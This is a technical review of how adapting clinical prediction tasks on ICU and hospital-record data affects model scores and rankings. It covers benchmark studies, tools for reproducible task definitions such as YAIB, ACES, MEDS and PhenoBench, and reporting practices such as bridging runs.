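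A researcher could also try several cohorts, endpoints or windows and report only the one that makes the new model look best. Readers usually can't distinguish this from a legitimate adaptation, because most papers describe only the final setup. A gain reported this way is less trustworthy, although the motive for choosing a setup doesn't affect whether two scores are comparable.

*Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) looked for signs of this kind of selection in AUROCs collected from the abstracts of medical papers. Researchers often call an AUROC "good" or "excellent" once it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, which may tempt them to reanalyze their data until the score crosses the next threshold. The study found more values than expected just above these thresholds and fewer just below.

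This pattern is good evidence that some results were selected, but it doesn't show how. Researchers could have changed the cohort, tried more models, or left a disappointing study unpublished. The abstracts also cover clinical prediction in general, so the pattern can't show how common such selection is in work on hospital records.

Tests for publication bias are harder to interpret. They look for an imbalance between small and large studies, and they work best when all the studies estimate the same quantity. If small studies tend to cover narrower cohorts that are easier to predict, they may score higher even if no results went unpublished. Lv and colleagues found signs of bias in AUROCs from training data, but not in those from validation data. A standard correction to the training AUROCs added 17 hypothetical missing studies and lowered the pooled score from 0.82 to 0.78.

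Johnson and colleagues show that researchers have a great deal of freedom in choosing a setup, but not that anyone abused it. They did not compare published setups with plans registered before the analysis, or rerun a model under many reasonable setups to see whether the published one was unusually favorable. Either check would give better evidence on whether researchers abused that freedom.

Some adaptations clearly weren't meant to raise the score. Futoma and colleagues made their own results look worse, and so did van de Water and colleagues when they chose a 30-hour minimum stay over a 24-hour one. However, a setup that lowers the new model's score can still favor the new model if it lowers the baseline's score by more. A reader would need both models' results under both setups to check.

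## Whether model rankings survive a change of task

A few studies have run the same models under several task setups, so readers can check whether the scores, the differences between models, or only the models' order carries over from one setup to another. If the scores carry over, a model with an AUROC of 0.90 on one task gets about 0.90 on the next. If only the order does, the best model stays best, but by an unknown margin.

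If models' scores stay the same when the task changes, so do the differences between them, and if the differences stay the same, so does the ranking. But the ranking can stay the same even if the differences change, and the differences can stay the same even if the scores change, as these invented AUROCs show.

| Model | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 | Setup 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
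| B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Every score is 0.10 lower in setup 2 than in setup 1, but the differences between models are the same. In setup 3, the order is still the same, but A's lead over B grows from 0.02 to 0.07. In setup 4, B scores higher than A.

### Twelve models on forty tasks

Pollet and McDermott ran the most direct test of this on hospital records. They listed 49 published approaches, arbitrarily picked five model families from the list, and added several strong baselines and recent competitors, for a total of 12 models. A separate AI coding agent re-implemented each model with the same template and checks, so that every model got about the same amount of effort.

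Every model was trained separately on each of 40 tasks, half using MIMIC-IV and half using NWICU, an intensive care database from Northwestern with 25,923 patients. The results therefore compare methods of building models, not finished models moved from one place to another.

For each database, experts wrote ten clinical tasks, such as predicting acute kidney injury within 48 hours for a patient who has been in the ICU for a day. The other ten were *generated tasks*, made by randomly choosing an event code and a prediction horizon. Examples include predicting whether staff will remove a certain size of intravenous catheter within two days, or whether the patient will have a portable chest X-ray within two years. Few hospitals would want these predictions, but if models rank in the same order on them as on clinical tasks, researchers can compare methods without the slow work of designing clinical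 tasks.

The table gives each model's average AUROC over the ten tasks in each setting, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | MIMIC-IV, generated | MIMIC-IV, clinical | NWICU, generated | NWICU, clinical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEDS-Tab-large (gradient boosting, millions of features) | 0.951 (1) | 0.860 (1) | 0.845 (1) | 0.818 (1) |
| MOTOR, fine-tuned (pretrained neural network) | 0.951 (2) | 0.832 (3) | 0.798 (4) | 0.723 (6) |
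| MEDS-EIC-AR (pretrained neural network) | 0.944 (3) | 0.833 (2) | 0.824 (2) | 0.797 (2) |
| MOTOR, with only a final logistic regression trained for the task | 0.942 (4) | 0.808 (5) | 0.782 (5) | 0.717 (8) |
| MEDS-EIC-AR without pretraining | 0.930 (5) | 0.812 (4) | 0.774 (6) | 0.741 (4) |
| RETAIN (neural network from 2016) | 0.925 (6) | 0.759 (9) | 0.806 (3) | 0.715 (9) |
| DuETT (pretrained neural network) | 0.910 (7) | 0.779 (7) | 0.772 (7) | 0.734 (5) |
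| ICU-XGBoost (gradient boosting, a few chosen features) | 0.904 (8) | 0.805 (6) | 0.749 (8) | 0.759 (3) |
| MEDS-Tab-tiny (gradient boosting, a smaller MEDS-Tab version) | 0.888 (9) | 0.763 (8) | 0.726 (9) | 0.719 (7) |
| TECO (neural network) | 0.875 (10) | 0.707 (10) | 0.706 (11) | 0.661 (10) |
| MEDS-Tab-LR (logistic regression) | 0.830 (11) | 0.689 (11) | 0.711 (10) | 0.595 (11) |
| BEHRT (neural network that reads mainly diagnoses) | 0.609 (12) | 0.605 (12) | 0.574 (12) | 0.563 (12) |

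Both the scores and the differences between models change from one setting to another. MEDS-Tab-large comes first in every setting, but its average ranges from 0.818 to 0.951. Its lead over fine-tuned MOTOR is practically zero on MIMIC-IV's generated tasks and 0.095 on NWICU's clinical tasks.

Model rankings hold up much better. For each of the 66 possible pairs of models, Pollet and McDermott checked whether the same model had the higher average in both settings. It did in 76% to 92% of pairs, compared with the roughly half expected if the rankings were unrelated. Agreement was significantly better than chance in all six comparisons between settings.

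Model rankings agreed most between the generated tasks on the two databases (92%), followed by the generated and clinical tasks on MIMIC-IV (91%). They agreed least between the generated and clinical tasks on NWICU. Changing the task within one database can therefore alter the rankings more than changing the database does.

Pretraining also raised the average AUROC of MEDS-EIC-AR in all four settings, but the gains were larger on NWICU (0.051 and 0.056) than on MIMIC-IV (0.014 and 0.021). An evaluation on MIMIC-IV alone would have correctly shown that pretraining helps this model, but would have been a poor guide to the size of the gain on NWICU.

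### How often a single task reverses the average order

A ranking based on ten tasks may still be wrong for one of them. Pollet and McDermott compared every pair of models on every task within each setting, which makes 660 comparisons. They counted a reversal whenever the model with the lower average did better on the task.

| Setting | Reversals | Variance from models | Variance from tasks | Variance from interaction |
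| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV, generated | 8.3% | 78.2% | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| NWICU, generated | 10.9% | 62.3% | 28.7% | 9.0% |
| MIMIC-IV, clinical | 15.2% | 51.0% | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| NWICU, clinical | 16.7% | 66.0% | 9.6% | 24.4% |

The last three columns split the variation in AUROC within each setting. Some of it comes from certain models being better on average, and some from certain tasks being easier for every model. The rest is *interaction*, where a model does better or worse on a task than its average and the task's difficulty would predict.

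ICU-XGBoost's rank on NWICU changes with the task. Of the 12 models, it ranks tenth on hospital readmission and first on acute kidney injury, where it beats even MEDS-Tab-large. Its average and the difficulty of each task suggest scores of about 0.72 for readmission and 0.79 for kidney injury, but it scores 0.62 and 0.86. Its features come from a set chosen for intensive care, which may be better suited to predicting kidney injury than a return to hospital weeks later.

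However, not all of the interaction is real. Each model has only one score per task, so the calculation can't separate a model's strengths on particular tasks from chance. Chance also affects the clinical tasks more, because some have few events. The test set for circulatory failure on MIMIC-IV has 45 positives, while every generated task has at least 150. Some of the extra reversals on clinical tasks may therefore be noise.

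Pollet and McDermott have some evidence that the interaction between task and model isn't all noise. Six clinical tasks, including low blood sodium and readmission, exist in both databases. If a task really favors certain models, the models should rank similarly on it in both. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The average τ was 0.60 when they paired each task with its counterpart and 0.44 when they paired it with one of the other five (p = 0.019). But when they compared the matched tasks with all 394 unmatched pairs of tasks, the difference was only 0.06, and its confidence interval included zero.

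### How the prediction horizon affects the order

Pollet and McDermott tested whether a task's time horizon could help predict which of their two best neural networks it would favor. During pretraining, MEDS-EIC-AR learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, which is usually close in time, while MOTOR learns to estimate how long it will be until various events occur. The researchers therefore expected MOTOR to do relatively better on tasks with longer horizons.

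The generated tasks on NWICU fit this expectation (rank correlation 0.80, p = 0.016). MOTOR scores 0.069 below MEDS-EIC-AR when predicting a heparin injection within three days, but 0.046 above it when predicting a chest X-ray within two years. The X-ray task has the longest horizon of the ten tasks and is the only one on which MOTOR is ahead. The correlation is weaker and not significant on MIMIC-IV (0.48, p = 0.16).

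They had a similar idea about BEHRT, which reads mostly diagnoses and so lacks the frequent measurements that matter over a few hours or days. Its AUROC rose with the horizon on MIMIC-IV (correlation 0.81, p = 0.015), but not on NWICU (correlation −0.14). BEHRT's one strong result among the clinical tasks was on MIMIC-IV, where it came fifth in predicting death within 90 days of hospital discharge, with an AUROC of 0.907.

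Each of these patterns is clear in only one database, and a different one each time. The tasks also differ in the event predicted, so a heparin injection and a chest X-ray may favor different models for reasons unrelated to the horizon. A better test would predict the same event at several horizons. Still, changing the horizon is one of the most common task adaptations, and these results suggest that it could sometimes change which model ranks first.

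### Large gaps make agreement easier

Agreement of 76% to 92% is less reassuring than it sounds because much of it comes from pairs of models whose scores are far apart. BEHRT comes last in every setting, so the 11 pairs that include it, out of 66, are always ranked the same way. Pollet and McDermott warn that their re-implementations may contain errors, and an error that made a model score badly everywhere would raise the agreement.

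Readers usually care more about models with similar scores. On MIMIC-IV's generated tasks, 16 of the 66 pairs of models differ by less than 0.02 AUROC, the size of many published gains. Three or four of these pairs switch order in each of the other three settings. Of the remaining 50 pairs, two switch on MIMIC-IV's clinical tasks, two on NWICU's generated tasks and nine on NWICU's clinical tasks. A small lead is therefore much more likely to reverse than a large one, at least when only the database or only the kind of task changes.

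The study has other limits. It covers two American databases, both built around critical care, and its sample of ten tasks per setting is small, which makes its estimates imprecise. The agreement between MIMIC-IV's generated tasks and NWICU's clinical tasks was 80%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 92%. Pollet and McDermott also trained each model only once per task. Retraining a neural network from a different random starting point can change its score, which could reorder nearly tied models. They also ranked models only by AUROC.

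### Other medical benchmarks

The choice of metric can matter a great deal. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six foundation models, which learn from many unlabeled records before researchers adapt them to a task. It used 14 tasks at Columbia University's hospital and six on MIMIC-IV, and included the best of four simpler baselines for each task.

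The seven entries ranked in nearly the same order by AUROC on both databases, with only one of the 21 pairs switching. The calibration rankings changed much more. The model CEHR-GPT dropped from first at Columbia to fourth on MIMIC-IV, and the best baseline dropped from joint second to joint fifth. However, the differences in calibration were small, which makes changes of rank more likely.

Jeanselme and colleagues also found that, with few labeled patients, the best foundation model usually beat the best baseline, except on rare conditions. Its lead often shrank as they increased the number of labeled examples from 100 to 100,000.

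The ranking of MOTOR and gradient boosting on MEDS-Tab features is stable within each of two studies but reversed between them. Jeanselme and colleagues rank MOTOR well above the best of four baselines, which include gradient boosting on MEDS-Tab features. Pollet and McDermott rank gradient boosting on these features above MOTOR in every setting. Both studies use MIMIC-IV, but their tasks, cohorts and training data differ, and Jeanselme and colleagues also require two years of records before each prediction. The version of MEDS-Tab is another possible cause, since the tiny version lost to fine-tuned MOTOR in all four of Pollet and McDermott's settings.

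Results on other medical data are also mixed:

- *TabBioMed* (2026) compares the ranks of 13 models on biomedical tables with their ranks on TabArena, a general benchmark for tabular data. Both have the same five models at the top overall. For yes-or-no predictions alone, only three of the top five match and Kendall's τ is 0.49, which means that about 74% of pairs agree.
- *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) changes only where the labels come from. For lung opacity, one model stays first with every source of labels, but the other strong models change places considerably.
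- When Gao and colleagues used each patient's first visit, their count-based models had the best AUROC on five of eight tasks. A system built from language models won the other three. With the last visit, the counts won four of seven tasks, the language models two, and a pretrained network one.

Cohen and colleagues' three sepsis models, by contrast, kept the same order under every onset rule.

A benchmark that researchers regularly rebuild from new records could be a good test of whether rankings last. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built one for language models that answer questions about a patient's chart. They evaluated nine models on 508 questions, then generated 1,000 new questions from admissions two years later, but tested only one model on the new set. That model's recall, the share of the expected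 facts that it found, was 0.73 on the original questions and 0.70 on the new ones. The two sets were therefore similar in difficulty, but nobody yet knows whether the nine models would keep their order.

Cahoon and colleagues checked how the ranking changes when the scoring changes. They had doctors approve alternative answers to 87 of the questions, then gave each response its best score against any approved answer. Average recall rose by 0.12. Among 38 combinations of model and search method, the top and bottom stayed the same, but one combination moved from tenth to fourth. The rankings in Pollet and McDermott's study were also most stable at the top and bottom.

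### Evidence from image classifiers

The idea that rankings are more stable than scores comes largely from research on image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in that field. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes an attempt to create a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new set, but the models generally kept their order.

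Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much larger change. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but with entirely different categories, using pictures from the web and labels that no human had checked. They trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. The best accuracy was about 0.60, compared with 0.85 on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets.

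The relative improvement was also similar, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as the oldest on both datasets. But the absolute difference shrank from 0.28 to about 0.20, so even here a gain measured in points of accuracy would not carry over from one dataset to the other.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, conclude from this research that ImageNet results support claims about how models rank on other image tasks, but not about their absolute accuracy. They add that the sizes of the differences between models change more easily than the ranking. For example, these differences shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per image.

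It is risky to assume the same for hospital records, for two reasons. First, Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that marked major advances over about a decade, so many of the gaps in accuracy were large. They note that designs with nearly equal accuracy could swap ranks by chance. Second, the order doesn't hold on every image dataset. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports results for 500 designs trained on several datasets. ImageNet performance was a fairly good guide to performance on many of these datasets, but on three of them some of the best ImageNet designs did extremely poorly.

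### What a stable order allows

A model that outperforms others by a wide margin under one shared setup will probably also do well under a moderately different one. Comparing scores from different papers is still unsafe. On MIMIC-IV, MEDS-Tab-large beats TECO on all 40 tasks, but TECO's average on the generated tasks (0.875) is higher than MEDS-Tab-large's average on the clinical ones (0.860). If two papers had each reported one of these averages, TECO would look like the better model.

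A baseline that appears in two papers only sometimes helps readers compare the papers' models. Suppose model A beats logistic regression in one paper, and logistic regression beats model B in the other. If those rankings hold on both tasks, A is probably better than B. But new models usually beat the baseline in their own papers, so the reader has to compare the sizes of their leads, which change with the task. MEDS-Tab-large leads logistic regression trained on the same kind of features by 0.12 on MIMIC-IV's generated tasks and by 0.22 on NWICU's clinical tasks. In YAIB, the GRU's lead over gradient boosting changed with the definition of sepsis.

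The baseline's features also have to match, as they did in YAIB. ICU-XGBoost and MEDS-Tab-large both use gradient boosting, but their averages differ by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the setting.

For research on methods, Pollet and McDermott suggest using generated tasks to measure the stable part of the ranking with little effort, then studying where individual tasks depart from it. This seems reasonable for ruling out weak methods, but less so for choosing between close ones. A hospital, however, wants the best model for one task and one group of patients. On a single clinical task, the average ranking put about one pair of models in six in the wrong order, so the hospital should test several of the leading models on its own task before choosing one.

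## How to make an adapted task transparent and reproducible

When a researcher changes a benchmark to suit a clinical need, others can interpret the new scores only if they know exactly what changed. Ideally, they could also rebuild both versions of the task and run their own models on them. Several tools now help with this, and they differ in how much they let an outsider check.

### From fixed benchmarks to shared cohort code

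A fixed benchmark does not allow changes, so a reader only has to check that a paper used it. But the benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues, for example, covers only one database and four tasks. Van de Water and colleagues point out that adding a dataset or task to such a benchmark requires editing its source code, which often has little documentation. Each edit creates a private version of the task, which may be one reason so few of the papers citing the Harutyunyan benchmark matched its setup.

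YAIB is designed to let users adapt a task openly. Users can replace any of an experiment's four stages: defining the clinical variables, selecting the cohort and computing the labels, preparing the data, and training and scoring the model. Each variable, such as heart rate, has one definition with a unit, a plausible range, and instructions for finding it in each database. A separate package applies the exclusion rules and reports how many patients they exclude.

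Text files record the remaining choices. A task file lists the endpoint, data source, input variables and preparation steps, and a separate model file lists the algorithm and its settings. A researcher can therefore run one model on two versions of a task, or two models on one version, and be fairly sure that nothing else has changed.

YAIB lets users change a task and report the result under the old name. Van de Water and colleagues ask users to publish their code with a detailed list of changes, but readers can check a result only if the users who report it do so.

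### Tasks written as events and windows

YAIB's definitions work only on databases that someone has already harmonized. *ACES* (Automatic Cohort Extraction System; Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) instead separates the logic of a task from the codes of any particular database. It reads a text file with two parts. The first part lists *predicates*, which are tests on single events, such as whether an event is an ICU admission. These differ between databases because hospitals use different codes. The second part defines the task using those predicates and can stay the same across databases. It names a *trigger*, the event that starts each example, and a set of time windows around the trigger, with rules about what must or must not happen in each.

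The program finds every trigger in the records and counts the relevant events in each window. It drops any example that breaks a rule, then moves on to the windows that depend on the ones it just checked. The output is a table with one row per example, giving the patient, the prediction time and the label. The table can also include the start and end of every window and the number of relevant events in each. Someone with access to the data who doubts a label can look up the window that produced it.

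Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reproduction. Researchers with the same database, predicates and task file can rebuild a cohort exactly. Those with private data can instead write their own predicates and reproduce the task conceptually, with different patients.

A task file also specifies details that a prose description can get wrong. One example in ACES's *Task Examples* is a task to predict death within a day, after a two-hour gap. The explanation puts the prediction time 24 hours after each trigger, but the file sets it at two hours, and the program follows the file.

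Short descriptions can also omit important rules. Xu and colleagues describe a sample task as predicting death within an ICU admission from the first 24 hours of data. A file for a task of the same name, justin13601's *First 24h in-ICU mortality*, adds a 24-hour gap after that period and excludes patients who die or leave the ICU during that gap. That task therefore covers only patients who stay about 48 hours or more, which a reader would not guess from the name.

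Another way to make definitions portable is to convert the records to a shared format first. *FoMoH* (Jeanselme et al., 2025), the comparison of foundation models described earlier, took most of its disease definitions from a public library that keeps every past version, and published them as files that run on any database in the OMOP format, which maps local codes to a shared vocabulary. Users don't have to write predicates, but their hospital must already have converted its records to OMOP.

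### A common format for records

ACES needs records as a sequence of events, which the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) provides. The MEDS project's *Medical Event Data Standard* describes a format that reduces nearly all hospital data to a subject, a time and a code, with other columns available for details such as a measured value. *MEDS & OHDSI* (McDermott, 2026) lists ready-made converters for MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID, AmsterdamUMCdb and several other sources.

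MEDS doesn't restrict what the codes are, so the two codes for heart rate in MIMIC-III, for example, could stay separate. This lets researchers share training code without first agreeing on a medical vocabulary, but they still have to define each task.

Two papers could use the same database, data format and task name and still have very different setups. For example, the software library PyHealth has an in-hospital mortality task for MEDS data. By default, according to PyHealth's documentation, the task gives the model all data from admission until just before discharge, and users who want a prediction early in the stay have to choose another option. The task also has no age limit because, as a note in the source code explains, the developers thought it unsound to assume one silently. The in-hospital mortality example in ACES's documentation uses data only up to hour 24 and requires a 48-hour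 stay.

MEDS-DEV adds shared tasks to the shared format through a public collection of ACES task files, predicates for each dataset, and instructions for training models. In the MEDS project's guide, a hospital with private records converts its data to MEDS, extracts a task, trains a model from scratch and scores it. The hospital can then send back the results without any patient data, so the model's developers never need access to its records.

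The guide also encourages hospitals to publish their predicates when they report results. Readers could then see how a hospital identified deaths and discharges without seeing patient records. For now, MEDS-DEV supports only yes-or-no predictions, and its developers are still working out how to mark which tasks suit which datasets.

### Versioned contracts

*PhenoBench* (Sapir, Diament and colleagues, 2026) records its tasks in the most detail. Its data come from a research study of more than 13,000 people with planned measurements, such as sleep recordings and continuous glucose monitoring, but an ICU benchmark could record its tasks in the same way.

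PhenoBench has 90 tasks, each with a fixed target, eligibility rule and timing. A Benchmark Track also specifies the permitted inputs, the part of the data to score and the main metric. Code enforces these choices, and a Task Card gives the clinical reason for the task, its sources, the baselines to compare against and known risks such as label leakage. Each released version stays fixed, so later changes don't alter what an older result means.

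People who propose a task based on a published study must first state whether it is an exact reproduction, an adaptation or a looser analogue. They must also choose the baselines before looking at the test results, which makes it harder to pick a comparison that makes the new model look good.

In June 2026, Sapir and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found 13 that they could run with PhenoBench's existing parts. Only one gave a close comparison with the original study. They describe ten others as useful analogues that fell short of parity, and two as weak. The studies drew on the same research cohort as PhenoBench, so a different population can't be the main reason so few matched closely. One in 13 isn't a replication rate, because the team was adapting the studies to a benchmark rather than trying to replicate each one faithfully.

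In PhenoBench, one method also scored differently on different participants. When a linear model predicted fasting glucose from age, sex and BMI, adding glucose-monitor data raised the share of variation it explained by 0.195. When PhenoBench included only participants who also had three other kinds of measurement, the gain was 0.145. The scores came from only 369 and 277 people, so chance may explain the difference, but a reader who didn't know about the restriction might have attributed it to the method.

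Storing a setup as separate fields lets software check whether two results are comparable. Sapir and colleagues asked seven language models 32 questions of this kind and gave them an explicit four-field rule. Six models gave the right verdict every time, though some of them often failed to give both the correct reason and the correct evidence.

### One task and one change

The file below expresses the core of YAIB's mortality task in ACES's language, following the pattern in ACES's documentation. The event codes are invented, and the text after each # is a comment.

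```yaml
predicates:                  # these differ between databases
  icu_admission:
    code: ICU_ADMISSION
  icu_discharge:
    code: ICU_DISCHARGE
  death:
    code: DEATH
  discharge_or_death:
    expr: or(icu_discharge, death)

trigger: icu_admission       # one example per ICU stay

windows:
  input:                     # observation window
    start: trigger
    end: start + 24h
    start_inclusive: True
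    end_inclusive: True
    index_timestamp: end     # prediction time
  gap:                       # minimum stay
    start: trigger
    end: start + 30h
    start_inclusive: False
    end_inclusive: True
    has:
      discharge_or_death: (None, 0)    # none allowed
  target:                    # outcome
    label: death
    start: gap.end
    start_inclusive: False
    end: start -> discharge_or_death
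    end_inclusive: True
```

The model uses data from the first 24 hours of the stay and makes its prediction at hour 24. The "gap" window enforces the minimum stay by excluding any stay with a discharge or death before hour 30. The outcome window then runs until the patient dies or leaves the ICU.

To lower the minimum stay to 24 hours, a researcher changes "start + 30h" to "start + 24h". Version-control software will show that line as the only difference. The change also starts the outcome window six hours earlier, so deaths between hours 24 and 30 now count toward the model's score.

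Writing the task this precisely raises the question of whether to include a stay that ends at exactly hour 30, which few papers would answer. The file excludes it, whereas YAIB excludes only stays shorter than 30 hours. This difference hardly matters if the database records times to the minute, but it could if the database rounds them to the hour.

The file doesn't cover the whole task setup. It sets the time range of the inputs but doesn't list the permitted variables, and it omits YAIB's age limit and missing-data rules, the data split and the metric. A paper would have to publish these separately, for example in YAIB's configuration files.

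### The record to publish

A paper that adapts a task should show how many patients each rule removes under the original and adapted versions. The numbers here are for an invented database.

| Stays excluded, in order | Stays left | Deaths left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Patients under 18 | 19,600 | 1,580 |
| No discharge time | 19,500 | 1,570 |
| Too few measurements | 18,900 | 1,510 |
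| Original task: under 30 hours | 12,000 | 960 |
| Adapted task: under 24 hours | 13,500 | 1,107 |

A reader can calculate from this that the change added 1,500 stays, of which 147 (9.8%) ended in death. Prevalence rose only from 8.0% to 8.2%, too little to explain a large rise in AUPRC.

The order of the rules affects how many patients each rule seems to remove in such a table. Many short stays also have too few measurements, so the measurement rule would seem to remove fewer patients if it came last. The order would not change the final cohort here, but it can when one of the rules keeps only one stay per patient.

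The rest of the record can be short:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Original task | ICU mortality, with a link to the exact version of the task file |
| Change | Minimum ICU stay of 24 hours instead of 30 |
| Reason | At hour 24, staff can't know who will still be in the ICU at hour 30 |
| Data | Name and version of the database, and of any program that converted it |
| Code | Exact versions of the cohort code, the task file and the local predicates |
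| Inputs and metric | Same as in the original task |
| Data split | Same as before for the original stays, with a stated rule for assigning the added ones |
| Baselines | Two earlier models, each run on both versions |

The record should include the version of the conversion program, because a new version could change which events the task file selects. *MIMIC-IV demo data in the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS)*, a small sample from PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC, gives both the program's version and the data split.

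Pollet and McDermott kept a similar record for their comparison of 12 models. They ran each experiment from a fixed version of the code and saved the configuration, dataset and task. They also tested each model on artificial data in which a single event code determined the label, to confirm that the model could learn the link. They then shuffled the labels to check that the model could no longer predict them. Tests like these can catch pipeline errors before anyone interprets the scores.

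For cohort restrictions, Tadigotla also recommends comparing the excluded patients with those who remain, and varying the threshold and reporting the results each time. For this task, a researcher could run the models with minimum stays of 24, 30, 36 and 48 hours so that readers could see whether the chosen value happened to favor the new model.

### The bridging run

Suppose one paper reports the score of model A on the original task and a later paper reports model B on the adapted task. If s(A, original) stands for the score of A on the original task, and so on, the difference between the two published scores has two parts:

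s(B, adapted) − s(A, original) = [s(B, adapted) − s(A, adapted)] + [s(A, adapted) − s(A, original)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same task, and the second compares one model on two tasks. The only score missing from the two papers is s(A, adapted), which the later paper can supply with a *bridging run* of model A on the adapted task.

Van de Water and colleagues tested the change from 30 to 24 hours on HiRID. Their logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.840 on the 30-hour version and 0.872 on the 24-hour version, where their GRU scored 0.882. Comparing the 30-hour logistic regression with the 24-hour GRU gives a difference of 0.042, of which 0.032 comes from the task and only 0.010 from the model.

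Running the GRU on the original task as well shows whether its lead depends on the change. It scores 0.848 there, a lead of 0.008. Scores in this experiment typically varied by 0.002 to 0.004 between repeated runs, so leads of 0.008 and 0.010 are practically the same.

The difference between two scores can't always be split this clearly between the model and the task. In YAIB's sepsis experiment, gradient boosting scored 0.759 under YAIB's definition and the GRU scored 0.892 under the definition by Calvert and colleagues, a difference of 0.133. Changing the definition first lowers gradient boosting's score by 0.137, and switching to the GRU then adds 0.270. Switching to the GRU first adds 0.033, and changing the definition then adds 0.100. Both calculations are correct, but the GRU's advantage depends so much on the definition that no single number describes it. A paper should therefore report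 the scores of both models under both definitions.

Rerunning the baseline on the original task is also safer than copying its published score. If the rerun gives 0.81 where the original paper reported 0.84, something differs in the cohort, the model or the data preparation, and the researcher should find out what before using the baseline to relate the adapted task to the original.

The baseline also needs adequate tuning on the adapted task. Van de Water and colleagues gave every neural network 30 rounds of automatic tuning and every simpler model 50. A baseline that keeps its settings from the old task may score poorly for that reason alone, which would make the new model look better than it is.

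Retraining on the adapted task changes both the patients the model learns from and the patients it ranks. A researcher can separate these effects here because every stay in the 30-hour cohort is also in the 24-hour cohort. The researcher can train a model on the 24-hour cohort, then score it once on the whole test set and once on the test stays of at least 30 hours. The difference between these scores comes entirely from the test stays shorter than 30 hours. No patient should be in the training set for one version and the test set for the other, because a model could then be scored on patients it was trained on.

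Bridging runs take work, especially when the earlier model has no usable code. AI coding agents, like those that rebuilt the 12 models for Pollet and McDermott, make that work easier.

### What reporting guidelines cover

TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what papers on clinical prediction models should report. It includes the data source, the eligibility criteria, the outcome and its time horizon, the predictors and when they were measured, how participants moved through the study, and how many had the outcome. Johnson and colleagues would have found it much easier to rebuild their 38 experiments if the original papers had reported these details.

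The checklist also includes an item on identifying differences between the data used to develop a model and the data used to evaluate it, but this doesn't cover differences between two papers that use the same task name. TRIPOD+AI has no item on how a task differs from a published benchmark, or on running earlier models on the new version. It includes an item on whether the code is available but doesn't require authors to release it. A paper could satisfy the whole checklist and still compare its score with one from a different task.

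Tadigotla, whose appraisal adapts an earlier version of TRIPOD, also recommends publishing the scripts that build the cohort, exact patient counts at each exclusion, and machine-readable model settings. When the data are restricted, Tadigotla suggests publishing artificial examples or summary statistics that others can use to check the code.

### When the same file selects different patients

The same code can define different tasks on different datasets, because the local data may mean different things. In MEDS, a subject is usually a person, but in eICU it may be a single hospital admission. A rule that keeps each subject's first ICU stay could then keep several stays by the same person. A split by subject could also put one person's records in both the training and test sets.

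The recorded times of events can also change the labels. In the ICU task above, the outcome window closes at the first discharge or death. If a hospital's system records a dead patient's discharge a minute before the death, the window closes too early and the patient counts as a survivor. Another hospital could run the same file and label every death correctly. PyHealth's mortality task avoids this by using a discharge code for death, but not every database has one.

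Pollet and McDermott ran into these limits when they wrote clinical tasks for MIMIC-IV and NWICU in ACES. They adapted a task from one database to the other when the necessary information was available, and otherwise kept it specific to one database. McDermott plans for MEDS-DEV tasks to be "conceptually identical" across datasets. Deciding whether two tasks meet that standard takes clinical judgment, because a program can check that a predicate runs but not that it captures the same event in both datasets.

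A file can also run without errors but select almost nobody. Xu and colleagues ran their sample tasks on 47,954 patients from MIMIC-IV. The task of predicting a weak heartbeat on ultrasound within nine months of a heart recording selected only 14 of them. Publishing patient counts makes such problems obvious.

Harmonization can lose detail. YAIB gives researchers the same variables in several databases, but these are mainly vital signs, laboratory tests and data needed to define outcomes. Van de Water and colleagues say that medications and patients' other illnesses need more work with clinicians. They advise users to consider the compromises and to validate a model clinically before relying on it. MEDS can keep more of the original data because it leaves the codes unchanged, but each hospital then has to map the codes when it writes predicates, and two hospitals may map them differently.

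Privacy rules make an adapted task harder to check, because most readers can't see the patient records. YAIB comes with small open samples of MIMIC-III and eICU, so anyone can at least confirm that the code runs. PhenoBench lets outside researchers submit a model in a software container, which its staff run on the private data without sharing any records. Readers who trust the staff can trust the resulting score on a fixed task. However, outsiders can't confirm that the right people are in the cohort, and the submitted model can't learn from the study's data during the evaluation.

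### Fixed or adaptable tasks

Researchers who use a fixed task don't need a bridging run. Bellamy and colleagues could compare LSTMs with logistic regression across papers because those papers used the same benchmark unchanged. A fixed task also leaves researchers less room to choose a flattering setup. It helps researchers without clinical colleagues to advise them, which is partly why YAIB includes a set of default tasks.

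But a popular fixed task can have unintended effects on a field. Van de Water and colleagues think MIMIC-III became the default database partly because so many people already used it, which skewed research toward patients at one US hospital. Any questionable rule in a fixed benchmark also carries over into every paper that uses it. Xu and colleagues argue that a single static benchmark can't cover the variety of tasks clinicians care about, or the private datasets on which many hospitals would want to test a model.

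With adaptable tools, researchers can test whether a model still leads after reasonable changes to the task, which they can't do with a fixed benchmark. Van de Water and colleagues consider some choices in any task definition arbitrary, and they want researchers to compare models across several versions. That comparison works only if researchers run the same models on each version. If twenty papers use YAIB to create twenty different mortality tasks, their scores will be no easier to compare than before, although readers will have a better chance of finding out why the scores aren't comparable.

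The most practical policy is probably to report results on both the adapted task and the unchanged default, which usually takes one extra run per model. This requires the default to remain available in its original form, as PhenoBench's released versions do.

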